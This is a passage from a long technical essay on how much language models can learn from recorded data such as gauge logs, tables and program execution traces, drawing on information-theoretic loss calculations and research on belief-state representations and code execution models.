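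Pipeline designers have had little reason to notice any loss of records. Gowtham and colleagues chose their rules partly by training small models on the resulting text and scoring them on nine multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, commonsense and school science. None of these tests requires reading a table or predicting a measurement, so a filter could delete every gauge log on the web without lowering the scores.

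### Tables collected in bulk

TabLib, a public collection from Common Crawl and the code-hosting site GitHub, contains 627 million tables. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) set out to build a training set from it and judged most of it unsuitable. The poor material they mention includes "numerous system logs with inscrutable statistics", tables of software documentation, and call sheets with personal details.

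The filter removed 97.91% of the tables and left about 4 million, containing 2.1 billion rows and roughly 100 billion tokens. Going from 627 million tables to 4 million would be a 99.4% cut, so the stated rate probably refers to distinct tables, of which there would have been about 190 million. Several rules are especially likely to exclude records. The filter drops any table whose cells are all of one type, which excludes a plain grid of readings. It also drops short tables, apparently those under 64 rows, so it would exclude the 30-line gauge log. Other rules remove code, personal information, and columns or rows with too many missing values, and sensor logs often have gaps.

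These rules suit the purpose of Gardner and colleagues, who wanted a model that predicts one column of a table from the others and therefore needed tables with a column worth predicting. In their illustration, a row gives a date, 1.0 for precipitation and 11.699 for the maximum temperature, and the model has to predict the weather, "rain". The training loss applies only to the answer, so the model isn't directly trained to predict the temperature or the precipitation.

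The team trained Llama 3 8B this way after Meta had pretrained it, and used about 8 billion of the 100 billion tokens. Their 98% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much ordinary pretraining discards. It does suggest that raw tables are much less useful than their number implies, because a log whose column headings nobody can interpret may accurately record what a machine did and still be impossible to connect to anything else in the corpus.

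### Code, and the mixtures nobody publishes

Code needs a separate count because developers often add it in bulk. In their code experiments, Li and colleagues took at least a quarter of the training tokens from The Stack v2, a collection mostly of source code from GitHub. That quarter should not be added to the recorded share, because source code is mostly asserted text and only the saved output of a run is recorded. The Stack v2 includes some notebooks, which can store output next to the code, and a sample of them would show how much output the collection holds. Any execution traces that a developer adds on purpose also need a separate count.

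Anyone can carry out the whole procedure on an open dataset. Wettig and colleagues point out that FineWeb and DCLM, each with trillions of tokens, came with no summary of their contents, so outsiders have to do this work themselves. The procedure is usually impossible for leading commercial models, because their developers tend to describe pretraining data by broad origin, such as public web pages and licensed material, without giving the proportions of code, tables or other content. Meta has disclosed more than most, including that Llama 3 trained on over 15 trillion tokens. But according to Wettig and colleagues, its paper mentions only briefly that Meta used classifiers to reduce material it considered over-represented. If Structured Data made up 2.1% of Llama 3's corpus, as it does in the WebOrganizer corpus, that would be about 315 billion tokens, but nothing Meta has published confirms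 or rules out this figure.

A method by Jonathan Hayase and colleagues (2024) indirectly infers the mix of text in a private corpus from its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Common tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of pieces that occurs most often in a body of text, so the order of the joins partly reflects which kinds of text were common. The estimate may not match the pretraining data, because a developer may build the tokenizer from different text. The method also needs samples of each kind of text it looks for. It could plausibly separate code from English prose, but probably not a real gauge log from an invented one.

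## Calculating what a record can teach a predictor

We cannot tell from the number of recorded tokens in a corpus how much each one can change what a network learns. Some records are so random that no knowledge would help predict them, while others become much easier to predict once a network has learned a fact behind them. We can calculate the difference using the log loss.

### Noise, rules and hidden variables

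Suppose that in some context the next token is $x$ with probability $p(x)$, while the network gives it probability $q(x)$. The network's average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The entropy doesn't depend on $q$, so training cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the network's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. Training on a record can improve the network's predictions only by reducing this divergence.

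If a river has ice in 30% of Marches, each line of its gauge log has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A network that gives ice a 1% probability adds 1.12 bits of divergence per line to that.

A network can predict some tokens from a rule alone. In the gauge log, "1995-03" always follows "1994-03", and in the drug trial sentence the p-value follows from the test statistic and the number of patients. Once the network has learned the rule, it can compute these tokens from the context, and its loss on them falls almost to zero. The first line of the log doesn't reveal the rate of ice, so the network must either estimate this hidden variable as it reads or have learned it already. The loss that remains after that comes from noise.

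How much of a record is noise depends on what the predictor can know. Suppose that a third of winters are cold and the rest mild, and that the river has ice in 80% of Marches after a cold winter and 5% after a mild one. The overall rate is still 30%. But for a network that knew which winters were cold, the entropy would be only 0.43 bits per line instead of 0.88. Over 30 years, that network would save 13.5 bits that a network with only the overall rate would have to treat as noise.

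### The river log in bits

The log has 30 lines, 9 of them with ice. The table compares four ways of predicting the word that ends each line.

| Predictor | Loss on the log | Excess over knowing the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives ice 30% throughout | 26.4 bits | 0 |
| Gives ice 1% throughout | 60.1 bits | 33.7 bits |
| Starts ignorant and learns from the lines | 28.7 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Starts 99% sure of the 1% figure but can change its mind | 35.4 bits | 8.9 bits |

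The 33.7 bits seem to be a strong push toward the truth. A network that has learned from the travel guides and applies them rigidly to the log predicts it very badly, because each of the nine icy Marches adds 6.64 bits to its loss.

But a network can also adjust to the text it has just read without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The third predictor in the table does this with Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating a rate from a count. After $n$ lines, $k$ of them with ice, it gives ice a probability of

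$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The predictor's estimate of the rate of icy years starts at 50% and ends at 31%. Its total loss is only 2.3 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the rate from the start, whatever order the icy years came in. That is about a third of the loss from a single word on a travel page to which the network gave a probability of 1%. The excess is slightly higher than the average of about 1.6 bits over all the logs that a river with a 30% rate could produce.

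Starting with a strong false belief changes this only a little, as long as the network gives the alternatives some probability. The fourth predictor gives 99% to the guides being right and 1% to the rate being anything. That adds another $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, to its loss. If the log began with two icy Marches, the probability it gives the guides would drop from 99% to about 3%.

So storing the river's true rate in the weights reduces the training loss very little if only one log records the river. Learning the general skill of estimating a rate from a column of outcomes reduces it much more, because that skill helps predict every log in the corpus.

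### Many logs that share a hidden variable

Storing a fact is more useful when many records depend on it. Suppose the corpus has logs from many rivers that freeze independently of each other, all at a 30% rate. A network that relearns the rate in each log has an excess of 1.6 bits every time, while a network that carries its estimate from one log to the next has to learn it only once.

| Logs | Excess if relearned in each | Excess if carried over | Saving |
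|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits | 0 |
| 10 | 16 bits | 3.2 bits | 13 bits |
| 100 | 158 bits | 4.9 bits | 153 bits |
| 1,000 | about 1,580 bits | 6.5 bits | about 1,570 bits |

The saving grows in proportion to the number of logs, while the prediction loss from learning the rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of lines. Real rivers won't all have the same rate, but a network could still get most of the saving by storing the range in which rates usually fall.

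The winters are a better example because a single log reveals so little about them. Ice on one river in March 1996 is only moderate evidence of a cold winter. If five rivers share the same pattern and four of them had ice, the odds in favor of a cold winter are about 6,900 to 1. Storing 30 winters as cold or mild takes at most 30 bits, and this lowers the loss on each further log covering those years by 13.5 bits, so three such logs save more bits than the storage takes. If no author in the corpus had noticed which winters were cold, the network would now represent a truth no author holds, learned from logs that never mention winter.

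These calculations describe an ideal learner. Actual training adjusts billions of weights slightly after each batch of text, and a saving of 1,570 bits is tiny next to the total loss on a corpus. At GPT-J's 3.6 bits per token, 200 billion tokens come to about 720 billion bits. Whether training achieves a saving that small probably depends on how easily the network can represent the fact, which the formula doesn't take into account.

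### Right in the log and wrong in the prose

Even a network that stores the winters or the rate has no reason, so far, to use them when it writes about the river. The total loss on a corpus is a sum over contexts:

$$L = \sum_c n_c\left[H(p_c) + D(p_c \,\|\, q_c)\right]$$

Here $n_c$ is how often context $c$ occurs, $H$ is the entropy and $D$ is the divergence. The network's probabilities in the travel guides and in the log appear in separate terms. No term compares them, so a network can contradict itself between the guides and the log without any penalty.

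Something other than the loss would have to connect the log, the ferry timetable and the guide, and the most likely candidate is limited space. A network has a fixed number of weights and activations, so one representation of the river that serves all three may take less space than a separate one for each. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point out that for natural language, or even board games, a full record of what an ideal predictor would track would not fit in a network's activations, so the network would have to compress it. They leave open what the compression would keep or discard.

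Sharing can also spread the error. Suppose the network had to use a single probability of ice for both the log and the guides. With 1,000 guide pages that say "never" and 30 log lines, 9 of them with ice, the best single value would be 9 in 1,030, or 0.9%. Because the guide pages far outnumber the log lines, the network would be wrong about the log too, with an excess of about 35 bits. Sharing helps the network learn the truth only if it keeps what the river does separate from what guide writers say about it, so that it can learn the first from the log and the second from the guides. Such a network could answer correctly if someone asked about the river itself, though some experiments find that patterns learned from records stay tied to the context in which the network learned them.

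### Prediction can be harder than writing

The record in the sums above is simple enough for an ideal predictor to master. For other text, an ideal predictor could do far more than the writer could. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) uses this difference to argue against the view that a model trained on human text could never become smarter than the humans who wrote it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have 300 digits each and the smaller one comes first, a predictor that can't factor the product has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on that prime, while one that can has almost none. The second prime then follows by division. Another example is a list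 of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that looks random. It is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one.

Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, and news stories whose outcome nobody could have foreseen. He credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Shai and colleagues quote a similar statement Sutskever made on a podcast in March 2023.

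Results sections and news reports matter most here. A reporter who writes that a bridge closed knew about the closure, so the sentence states a truth its author holds. But a network that predicts such sentences better than the reporter could have the day before must have learned something about why bridges close, and that may be something no author noticed. The argument also covers text that teaches nothing about the outside world. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that gives a 20% probability to the next nonsense word somebody makes up, and such a mind would have learned about the speaker.

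Some of the confusion comes from treating prediction as a kind of imitation. A reader in the LessWrong thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains the difference with the hash list. A program built to produce convincing lists could do so flawlessly by picking a phrase, computing its hash, and printing the hash before the phrase. But training scores a network on the particular hash that appears on the page, and a guess at some other phrase's hash is almost always wrong. The network does best by spreading its probability evenly over the possible characters and then predicting the text as if the hash weren't there. A network that made the best predictions it could would therefore generate lists whose hashes didn't match their phrases.

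### What a limited predictor will bother to learn

In a comment on the post, Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agrees that predicting internet text can require more than human intelligence, but he disputes what this implies about what real models learn. He argues that a real network has limited computation and has to use it where it lowers the loss most. Modeling in detail how somebody produced a list of random numbers would waste that computation. Kulveit divides human mistakes into systematic and random ones. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the thinking that led to it, while predicting a random one is like predicting the lottery.

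He also rejects Yudkowsky's claim that a GPT model's task is harder than being a human. He argues that brains predict too, and that the unlimited version of their task, predicting everything the senses will receive, is just as hard. Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong that he only meant that being an actual human is not enough to do the GPT task, and that he was answering the claim that imitation caps what a model can learn.

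Kulveit's point fits the river calculations. The log's 26.4 bits of entropy correspond to his random errors, and a network should use no capacity on them. The shared winters are worth learning if enough logs depend on them. The reward for learning the 300-digit primes is huge, but training can't find them, so the size of the reward alone is a poor guide to what training will produce.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related point under the same post, using a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games is unimpressive. He expects models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but to transform the world long before they come near that limit.

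Christiano's more important question is where a model's good thinking comes from. A model could reason well because that helps it predict what people will write, or because it is predicting people who reason. He suggests comparing the model's answers when it predicts the outcome of a news story directly with its answers when it predicts a person working through the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. Christiano thinks each method is better in some ways, since a model also has a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack.

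The distinction separates two routes to a new truth. A network might find the cold winters because doing so lowers its loss on the logs, which is the route the sums describe. Or it might learn from statistics textbooks how people detect a common cause, then apply that method when somebody pastes five logs into a prompt. The second route gets its method from asserted text and needs the records only when the model applies it. A model could name the cold winters correctly by either route, so a correct answer doesn't show which one it took.

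### Text that gives the outcome first

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every chess game that humans have played, but on no games played by computers. The commenter argued that this GPT might model the world champion brilliantly but would still lose badly to the chess program Stockfish, because Stockfish is designed to play good chess while the GPT would be trained to play like humans.

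Tom Shlomi replied that text often doesn't follow the order of events. For example, a game file may state the result before the moves. A network trained on such files learns to predict the moves given the result, so putting "White wins" at the top of a new game should produce better play. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play this way.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose that in some position players choose move A 90% of the time and win 40% of those games, and choose move B 10% of the time and win 70%. Overall they win 43%. Among the games White won, B's share is

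$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.43} \approx 16\%.$$

The result at the top raises the probability of B from 10% to 16%. In an even position, the result can make a move at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3, times as likely, so a move that humans play once in 10,000 games would still be rare. The maximum is much higher in positions where humans seldom win. If White wins one game in 1,000, the right move could become up to 1,000 times as likely. But a network would need either a great many such games or a real understanding of the position to know which move was right. In his answer, titotal allowed that a future GPT might beat the best human, but called this pattern-matching on human games and said Stockfish has no such limit.

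The ordering matters well beyond chess, because much recorded text puts results first. An abstract gives a trial's finding before the paper gives the data, and a headline gives the outcome before the events. If the gauge log began with the line "ice in 9 of 30 Marches", the loss on the lines below would fall from 26.4 to 23.8 bits for a network that keeps count, and the network could predict the last line with certainty. Shlomi's most extreme example is a list of circuits in which the outputs come before the inputs. A perfect predictor of that text could solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. He doesn't expect any GPT to do this, and he attributes that to the limits of training and architecture, since the loss function sets no such limit.

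### Do networks really track hidden variables?

The sums say that tracking a hidden variable lowers the loss. Shai and colleagues tested whether networks do it, on artificial text where they knew the right answer. They wrote small programs called hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and write a token at each move. The network sees only the tokens. An ideal reader would keep a belief state, a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every token $x$:

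$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_k b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the current probability of hidden state $i$, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process in state $i$ outputs $x$ and moves to state $j$.

One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are equally likely again after the reader sees "1, 0", but now the next token must be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the reader will know exactly where the cycle is once it appears. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this information and predict worse later.

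They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a process with three hidden states. For each text they calculated the ideal belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given that text. They then fitted a linear probe to read these probabilities from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The ideal beliefs form an intricate repeating pattern when plotted in a triangle, and the probe recovered this pattern, which emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the probe no longer recovered it.

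A second process writes two random digits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has five hidden states, but an ideal reader passes through 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). In this network the beliefs were spread over several layers, and the probe recovered them only when it read all the layers together. The result also supports part of Yudkowsky's case, since predicting this text ideally requires tracking more states than writing it does.

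These networks were tiny, with vocabularies of two or three tokens, and the probe shows only that the information was present, not that the network used it. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a network could compute such beliefs. The ideal update goes one token at a time, but a transformer's attention processes all earlier tokens at once. They found that attention adds up a separate correction from each earlier token, giving more distant tokens less weight, and that the next stage of the network turns this rough sum into something close to the ideal belief.

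Ordinary text is harder, because nobody knows its hidden variables. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding one. He had an existing language model write about 100 million tokens of ordinary prose while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions, which were arranged in a ring so that he moved only between neighbors. He then trained a new network of 110 million parameters on the prose alone. A probe of this network recovered an ideal observer's belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. It named the right direction 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer, who knew the whole setup. A network trained on prose without nudges gave a much lower R².

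A further control weakens the result. Jerpelea trained another network on text in which the nudges jumped between directions at random, so there was no ring to learn, and it still reached 0.41. Most of the tracking therefore seems to come from recognizing the direction in the words, and only the last 0.08 from knowing how directions follow each other. He still found that the eight directions formed a ring inside the network trained on the ring text, and that the true order fitted better than the other 2,519 possible orders.

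The evidence from a large model reading unaltered prose is thin. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that might together encode a belief. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the features together predicted the next token better than any one of them alone. Only one of those five also stood out when he changed the activations to test whether the output changed as expected, and it appeared to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. He calls the evidence preliminary. The candidates he could interpret concern grammar, register and style, which a model would need to track whether or not the text was true.

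Records resemble the artificial processes more than prose does, and commercial-style models do seem to handle such processes in context. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, 2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study, so the models had almost certainly never seen them. Probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the belief inside the network with a different one shifted the predictions to match the new belief, while a random replacement had no such effect. This is better evidence than the 2024 experiment offered that the network uses the belief. Balcells and colleagues can't rule out that part of the effect works through the next-token probabilities, and they chose processes with low entropy and a distinctive pattern of beliefs,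 so the result may not hold for every process. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a case closer to a gauge's readings, in which a model must infer the mean and spread of a distribution from its prompt, and finds that the inferred values lie on smooth curved surfaces in the model's activations.

The models in Balcells and colleagues' tests learned slowly. Their divergence from the true probabilities fell for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, then leveled off. The final predictions of one 9-billion-parameter model were typically about as good as those of a simple rule based on the last three to five letters. The processes in these tests are more complicated than a river with a single rate, so the comparison with Laplace's rule is loose. Still, a 30-line log is much shorter than 5,000 tokens. If real networks learn a rate from a short log less efficiently than the ideal counter, their excess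 loss is more than 2.3 bits, and training gains correspondingly more from storing the rate in the weights.

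## Testing on program outputs and execution traces

Program output is the easiest kind of record for checking whether training teaches a model the process behind the text. Given a program and its input, the interpreter (the software that runs the code) determines every token of the output, so the entropy is zero and all of a network's loss is divergence that training could in principle remove. The supply has no practical limit, because a computer can keep running new programs. If a script picks a function and an input and saves the output, the saved line can be a truth no author holds, and a researcher can still check a model's answer by running the function again.

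### A loop that starts at 6

The Collatz rule takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Mathematicians conjecture that every starting number eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved it. This Python function counts the steps:

```
def f(n):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
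        steps += 1
    return steps
```

Starting from 6, it takes 8 steps.

| Step | n before | What happens | n after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | halve | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | triple and add 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | halve | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | triple and add 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | halve | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | halve | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | halve | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | halve | 1 |

A network that has to predict only the final output must produce the 8 directly. Neighboring inputs are little help, since 5 takes 5 steps, 7 takes 16, and 8 takes 3, while 26 takes 10 and 27 takes 111. For the starting numbers 1 to 20, the answers take 16 different values, and a network that had learned only how often each value occurs would have an average loss of 3.9 bits per answer. A transformer also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas the loop can run any number of times. As with factoring the product of two large primes, the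 context determines the answer, but the network may be unable to compute it.

An execution trace turns this one hard prediction into many easy ones. To predict a row of the table, the network needs only the previous row and one of two simple operations, which recur in the trace of every other starting number. A trace of every executed line, including the loop tests and the counter, has 35 lines for an input of 6. Mistakes accumulate over a trace, so a model that gets each line right 99% of the time gets all 35 right only about 70% of the time.

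### Can code alone teach what code does?

Most of the code in a corpus comes without its output. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that such code cannot teach a model what programs do. They use "form" for the observable marks of a language and "meaning" for the relation between those marks and something outside the language. For them, the meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They conclude that the model would fail however much code it had read, because the code contains no information about how to execute it.

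This is a thought experiment, not a proof, and its conclusion depends heavily on a corpus that in effect omits recorded tokens and keeps asserted ones.

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the real GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a function should return, such as `assert f(6) == 8`. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. They don't explain why ordinary next-token training, which rewards a network for predicting the 8, would not be enough. The 8 is partly a programmer's assertion and partly a record of what the interpreter computed, because somebody would probably have corrected the number or the function if the test had failed.

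Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalized the dispute over unit tests mathematically. Their learner has unlimited data and can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must give each expression a representation. A separate program, which can't ask questions, must then use the representations of two expressions to determine whether they have the same value in a given context.

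A learner can provably work out which expressions are equal if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can appear. Arithmetic with numerals and plus signs is an example. The learner lists every possible string, shortest first, and represents each expression by the position of the first string that equals it. "2+2", "1+3" and "4" all get the position of "4", so the learner can tell that they are equal by comparing positions. The learner then knows which expressions match, but not that 4 is a quantity.

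They also prove that the learner can fail once an expression's value depends on context, as it does in any language with variables. Their example is a function that returns whether a written number n is less than a constant M, which may be infinite and isn't given to the learner. If the function returns True for n = 10, 100 and 1,000, M could be infinite or 1,001, which give different results at n = 1,001. However many values the learner tests, if all return True, a finite M just above the largest would give the same results as an infinite one.

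The failure is real but narrow, because the proof requires the learner to make no errors in any context and to finish asking questions before it finds out which n it will face. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. A trace that printed the value of M would give the learner the answer in one line. A human who could test the program only from outside would also fail, so the theorem is weak evidence about language models in particular. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

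Small experiments agree with the direction of both theorems. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic language could consistently evaluate those expressions and compare their values. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed transparency and left the rest of the language unchanged.

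### Training a model on traces

Researchers were training networks to run programs well before large language models existed. Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever did so in *Learning to Execute* (2014), and most work of that period used toy or restricted programs. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues found that language models predicted a function's result better if they first wrote out the variables after every line, in what they called a scratchpad, than if they predicted it directly. To make up for a shortage of training data, CodeExecutor's developers (2023) mutated existing programs to produce new ones in bulk and recorded the variables line by line, according to Rahmani's *Debugging Code World Models* (2026).

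Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) scaled this up in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, calling the method Execution Tuning. They collected about 300,000 Python functions. A language model wrote some of the inputs and a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, supplied others, so probably no person has seen most of the outputs. They used the resulting 1.5 million-plus runs to fine-tune (further train) Llama 3.1 8B, and compared versions trained on outputs alone with versions trained on traces.

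They tested on CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short functions whose output the model must predict, and on just under 100 functions with nested loops from the MBPP benchmark.

| Training | CruxEval | MBPP, nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.8% | not reported |
| Final outputs only | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Traces with every variable on every line | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Traces with only the variables that changed | 79.7% | 77.4% |

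Extending the trace into called functions raised the MBPP figure to 80.6%. The model thus learned far more from the same functions and inputs when the record included the intermediate steps.

Mistakes also accumulate in these results. A version that predicted one line's state at a time got 96.3% of the states on CruxEval completely right. At that rate, it should get eight in a row right about 74% of the time, and it got 73.3% of whole functions right. This one-state version worked better on very long runs because it kept only the current state in view instead of the whole history. On the Collatz function with nine starting numbers up to 4,000, the model trained on outputs alone was right for the four smallest, up to 18, while the one-state version was right for eight of the nine. The one-state version made 619 correct predictions in a row for 3,038 and 14,055 in a row on a binary counter.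 To have an even chance of a run that long, a model must make no more than about one mistake per 20,000 lines.

This ability transferred little to tasks the model hadn't practiced. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed traces into the training of a code-writing model, the best mixture raised its scores on two code-writing tests by 1.8 and 0.8 points, which they don't regard as conclusive. Training on final outputs raised the score for predicting outputs from 36.4% to 41.8%, but lowered the score for working back from an output to an input from 42.9% to 41.1%.

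### Code World Model, with and without traces

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so it gives only indirect evidence about what records do during pretraining. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) gives more direct evidence from a larger project. It describes Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. The model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text and code, then on another 5 trillion in a stage the team calls mid-training. Mid-training is still mainly next-token prediction, but 30% of the text was data that the team had generated to teach the model how computers respond.

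The largest part of that data came from tracing more than 120 million Python functions. The team also had a language model write 262,000 solutions to programming contest problems, balanced between correct and incorrect ones, and traced a filtered subset. Incorrect solutions are still useful, because their traces accurately record what the programs do. Another 75 million items were prose descriptions of runs, which a language model wrote from the traces. The team discarded any description whose final answer differed from the interpreter's. This check confirms each description's final answer, but not every statement before it. An automated software agent also produced 3 million sessions of commands, code edits and the computer's responses.

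To measure the effect of each ingredient, the team trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same 6 trillion tokens of text and then varied the last trillion.

| Added in the last trillion tokens | Predicting outputs (CruxEval) | Predicting inputs (CruxEval) | Fixing real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| GitHub code changes | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
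| Code changes, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

The traces raised output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by nearly 6. The outputs in the fine-tuning experiment did not raise input prediction, so traces on this scale seem to teach something more general than running code forward. But the traces did not improve bug fixing. The agent sessions did, though the gain may come from imitating the agent, because each session contains an agent's commands as well as the computer's replies. These figures come from one model of each type, and the team reports no spread across training runs.

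The model without traces is a weak test of Bender and Koller's claim. It predicted 44.6% of outputs correctly after training on a lot of code, but that code surely came with unit tests, tutorials and saved results, which their thought experiment excludes.

The finished Code World Model also did better without traces, getting 94.3% of CruxEval outputs right when it reasoned in prose and 87.7% when it wrote out a full trace. Before the last stage of training, which rewarded correct solutions to coding and mathematics problems, traces had been ahead, 87.3% to 83.3%. Prose took more than twice as many tokens, 1,164 on average against 497.

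### What no trace contains

Some facts about programs cannot appear in a trace. For example, a trace can't show that a program runs forever, because it contains only the steps run so far. Similarly, a million traces of the Collatz function that all end at 1 don't prove that the next one will.

Meta's team tested whether models can tell if a program stops, using 230 small programs, half of which stop on every input and half of which don't. Answering "it stops" every time scores 50%. Code World Model scored 37% when it answered immediately and 94% when it could reason first. Qwen3-32B, an ordinary open model from Alibaba of about the same size, also scored 94% with reasoning, and it did better than Code World Model without it. The test therefore did not detect any special insight from traces into whether programs stop. The programs are small and self-contained, and the team warns that success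 on them may not carry over to real software. Still, with reasoning, both models could usually tell whether a program stops on every input, presumably by working through the code, since no finite record of runs can show this.

### Where the simulation breaks

Code World Model shows what remains hard when the record is perfect. Rahmani tested the finished model on two benchmarks in its trace format, and it got 85.0% of CruxEval and 91.4% of HumanEval right. Some failures occurred because the model writes out the program's state after every line, so a small function with a long loop can use up the 8,000 tokens allowed. This happened in 0.8% of the CruxEval cases and 4.1% of the HumanEval cases.

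Most of the model's wrong answers involved strings, the data type for text, which make up 46% of the outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the errors. Rahmani then built nested function calls with the same structure but different data types. For numbers, lists, sets and four other types, the model got every example right at five levels of nesting, though there were only ten examples per type. For strings, it got 75% right at two levels and 25% at five. He used only string functions that the model handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If its errors were independent, it would have gotten about 79% right at five levels.

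Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone, but in the string "a-.-.b" they merge with their neighbors, so a model that has to split the string at "-." gets an input without that token. The interpreter's rule is simple, and the training data contains countless examples of it, but tokenization obscures the separators the rule applies to.

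Rahmani's other experiment tested long runs of a program that repeatedly shuffles the values of five variables, which the model must track. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, though the model rarely misapplied a shuffle. It wrote down the wrong next command, even though the program was in its prompt, and every later state was then wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step and asked only for the resulting state, accuracy was still 90% after 128 shuffles. The model had learned to apply a shuffle better than it had learned to find the next command.

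### Answers that drift toward probable text

Even when a rule fully determines an answer, a model's training on other text may pull it toward a more common one. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding follows the same steps for any message, so a message's probability shouldn't affect accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

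Bayes' rule suggests why. Suppose the hidden message is "The river froze in Marsh", where Marsh is a village. A network might consider "March" 1,000 times as likely as "Marsh" in that position before it looks at the cipher. If it reads the cipher perfectly, the letters rule out "March" and the earlier odds don't matter. But suppose that it has a 1% chance of misreading the one letter that separates the words. The evidence then favors "Marsh" by 99 to 1, and the network's probability for "March" is

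$$\frac{1000 \times 1}{1000 \times 1 + 1 \times 99} \approx 91\%.$$

So when a model is slightly unsure of a rule, its answer can depend on which text is more probable in ordinary prose. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It did much better overall than earlier models, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable text.

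The evidence for newer models is less direct. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026) tested twelve models on 435 cases from real Python projects. Each model received the relevant code and had to predict whether a test would pass, its peak memory use, its running time, and which functions and lines would use the most time and memory. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer releases have since replaced. Code World Model was also tested.

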